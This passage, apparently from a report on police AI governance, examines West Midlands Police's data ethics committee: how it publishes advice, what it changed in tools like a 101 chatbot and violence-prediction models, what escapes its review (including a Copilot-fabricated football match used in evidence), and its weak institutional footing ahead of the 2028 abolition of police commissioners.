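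Publication also lets outsiders notice when an official's answer changes. In November 2019 the superintendent said there was no intention whatsoever of sharing the modern slavery tool's results with immigration authorities. A committee member later pointed out that having no plans to share them was not a commitment. In a written reply, published in West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020), the force admitted that it could not guarantee that Immigration Enforcement would never use the information, which would matter to a victim deciding whether to talk to the police.

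In the same document, the project team wrote that the tool's recall, the share of real cases it finds, was 60.6 percent, but that it failed to identify 17 percent of cases. A tool with that recall would miss 39.4 percent of real cases. The team may have calculated the 17 percent figure as a share of something else, but it didn't explain the difference.

However, the chief constable and the commissioner decide what to withhold, and they must explain to the committee, but not to the public, why they reject advice. The 2019 rules also called for an annual statement with, where applicable, the ratio of undisclosed to disclosed advice. West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* doesn't give that ratio, so readers can't tell how much advice remains private.

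### What the committee changed

Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) examined the committee's influence in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*. They interviewed ten members, six people from the police and the lab, and ten community representatives. They also read the minutes, which the commissioner's office had published for 19 of the committee's 20 meetings. They looked at some of the tools too, but could not see one of the two that were in live use because of confidentiality.

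Marion Oswald, who led the study, had chaired the committee since it began, and Claire Paterson-Young had been a member. Northumbria University says other people on the research team did the interviews and analysis. That reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the study was still partly an assessment of Oswald's own work, though it does include some sharp criticism.

When reviewing a model for managing repeat offenders, for example, the committee asked whether the data could indirectly reveal people's ethnicity, which the model didn't use. The lab tested this and found that it could not. Someone from the lab or the police said that such exchanges were useful but didn't fundamentally change what the lab produced. One committee member complained that the lab's revisions didn't always address the problem, while another thought the committee had improved almost everything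 it considered.

A chatbot for the police's non-emergency number, 101, changed more visibly. According to the 2024/25 report, members were concerned that callers might think they were talking to a person, so the force made it clear that they were talking to a chatbot. Members also asked what would happen if the chatbot couldn't understand someone, and the force let callers bypass it and speak to a human. This account comes from the commissioner's office, which runs the committee and has an interest in showing that it works, but callers could check both changes.

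Some officers thought the committee had too much influence. One complained to the researchers that the lab had built tools and then left them unused while it waited for permission, although the chief constable was supposed to decide. The University of Northampton summarised the study as finding that the committee had supported policing and not impeded it, which may be true overall despite this officer's complaint. If staff treat advice as permission, an advisory committee can come close to having a veto, at least until a senior officer tells them to stop waiting.

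People on the committee and in the police or lab were dissatisfied with what the committee learned about how the tools were used. The lab's data scientists often presented projects without being able to say what officers would do with the results. One interviewee from the police or lab wanted the committee to question the operational officers who had asked for the tools. Members were also concerned that projects didn't come back to the committee after the force started using them, and the researchers found no clear procedure for returning them. The committee could therefore approve a tool based on what the police promised and never learn whether they had done it.

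Some tools did come back to the committee after the police had started using them. In July 2020 the committee had asked for more information about two projects to predict where violence would happen. By February 2023 the police were using both and had written an evaluation for the committee (West Midlands Police, 2023). The tools divide the region into small squares and predict the violence in each for the next four weeks. Analysts use the predictions to recommend where to send a police taskforce. The committee could now ask about what the police had done with the tools, which is much easier than guessing what they might do.

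The researchers also thought the members paid a lot of attention to privacy and discrimination and much less to other rights. The published minutes explicitly mentioned the right to a fair trial and the right to life only once each. The lack of attention to the right to life matters to police officers, because a tool that correctly identifies a dangerous stalker might save somebody's life. A committee that considers only the harm of using a tool will sometimes give bad advice.

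### What escapes review

The 2019 rules covered only the lab's projects. This made sense when the force's own data scientists built most police AI, but officers can now use a general-purpose assistant without involving the lab.

In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted to MPs that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated a reference to a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. The force had included the match in material for the local safety group that decided to bar Maccabi supporters from a game at Aston Villa in November 2025. Guildford had earlier told MPs that the mistake came from a web search.

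The committee had raised questions about the violence tool three times before anyone could use it on a real person. An invented match got into the evidence for a real decision because somebody used an ordinary office program and nobody checked the answer. The chief constable did not know at first that AI had produced the match, so the force could hardly have asked the committee about that use beforehand.

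The committee's 2024/25 report doesn't list Copilot among its main reviews. A review might have helped by leading to a rule that staff must find the original source for any fact Copilot gives them. But the committee's usual questions are difficult to answer for a program with so many uses. Copilot's accuracy at summarising a meeting is a poor guide to its accuracy on football history, and volunteers who meet every few months can't examine each new use. The force would need rules for staff and regular checks of their work, with the committee reviewing the results.

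National systems also limit the committee's influence. The committee saw the violence tool because West Midlands Police led the project. The modern slavery tool, however, was due to start in West Yorkshire, where the chief constable had no duty to consider the committee's advice. The committee has also commented on a Home Office facial recognition project. It can advise its own force against using a national system, but it can't make the Home Office redesign one.

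Oswald (2023) proposed a broader solution in a letter to the government. Reviews would be part of developing or buying AI, and they would have enough resources and the support of senior leaders. Organisations would share the lessons with regulators and suppliers. Forces could then learn from each other's reviews, which would be especially useful when many forces buy the same system from one company.

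### Losing the commissioner

The committee is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. In 2024/25 it was still reviewing projects, including an algorithm for identifying high-risk stalkers and their victims, which it asked to see again after more work. The commissioner's office says that new rules have clarified the panel's remit and strengthened its independence. But the office's chief executive became a member that year, and its head of policy joined to support the panel. Their involvement may make it harder for the force to ignore the panel, but they work for the commissioner, one of the two people the panel advises.

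The panel depends heavily on a few people's interest. Tom McNeil, an adviser to the commissioner and later assistant commissioner, championed it from the start but has since left. The deputy chief constable attended the November 2019 meeting. By March 2024 the chair was asking whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024).

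That month the members also heard that a court had blocked a plan to transfer the commissioner's powers to the regional mayor. According to the June minutes in West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024), the commissioner, Simon Foster, won re-election in May and wanted to make the committee a core function of the office. But in November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in England and Wales when their terms end in May 2028. Mayors will take over their work where possible.

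The duty to hold the chief constable to account will continue after 2028, but it doesn't require an ethics panel. The panel consists of volunteers with other jobs. It has no budget or legal existence of its own, and the commissioner's office supplies its secretariat. A mayor could keep it, merge it with another committee or stop arranging meetings. Britain's AI Security Institute moved intact when the government broke up its department, but it had a large staff and several parts of government wanted its work.

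| Feature | What the panel has | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An agreement between the commissioner and the chief constable | Weak |
| Budget line | None, and a secretariat from the commissioner's office | Weak |
| Leaders | A chair chosen by the commissioner, and members whom the commissioner and chief constable can remove only jointly | Moderate |
| Function | Advice, the easiest kind of work to drop | Weak |
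| Outside supporters | Praise from a House of Lords committee, researchers and campaigners, but nobody who relies on it | Moderate |
| Access | Detailed papers and answers from staff, but little information after launch | Moderate |
| Approval steps | Required review of the lab's projects under the 2019 rules, but no power to block them | Moderate |

The chief constable could help protect the panel before 2028 by requiring the force to obtain its published opinion before buying or switching on any new AI system. This would be the force's own rule, so it would not disappear with the commissioner.
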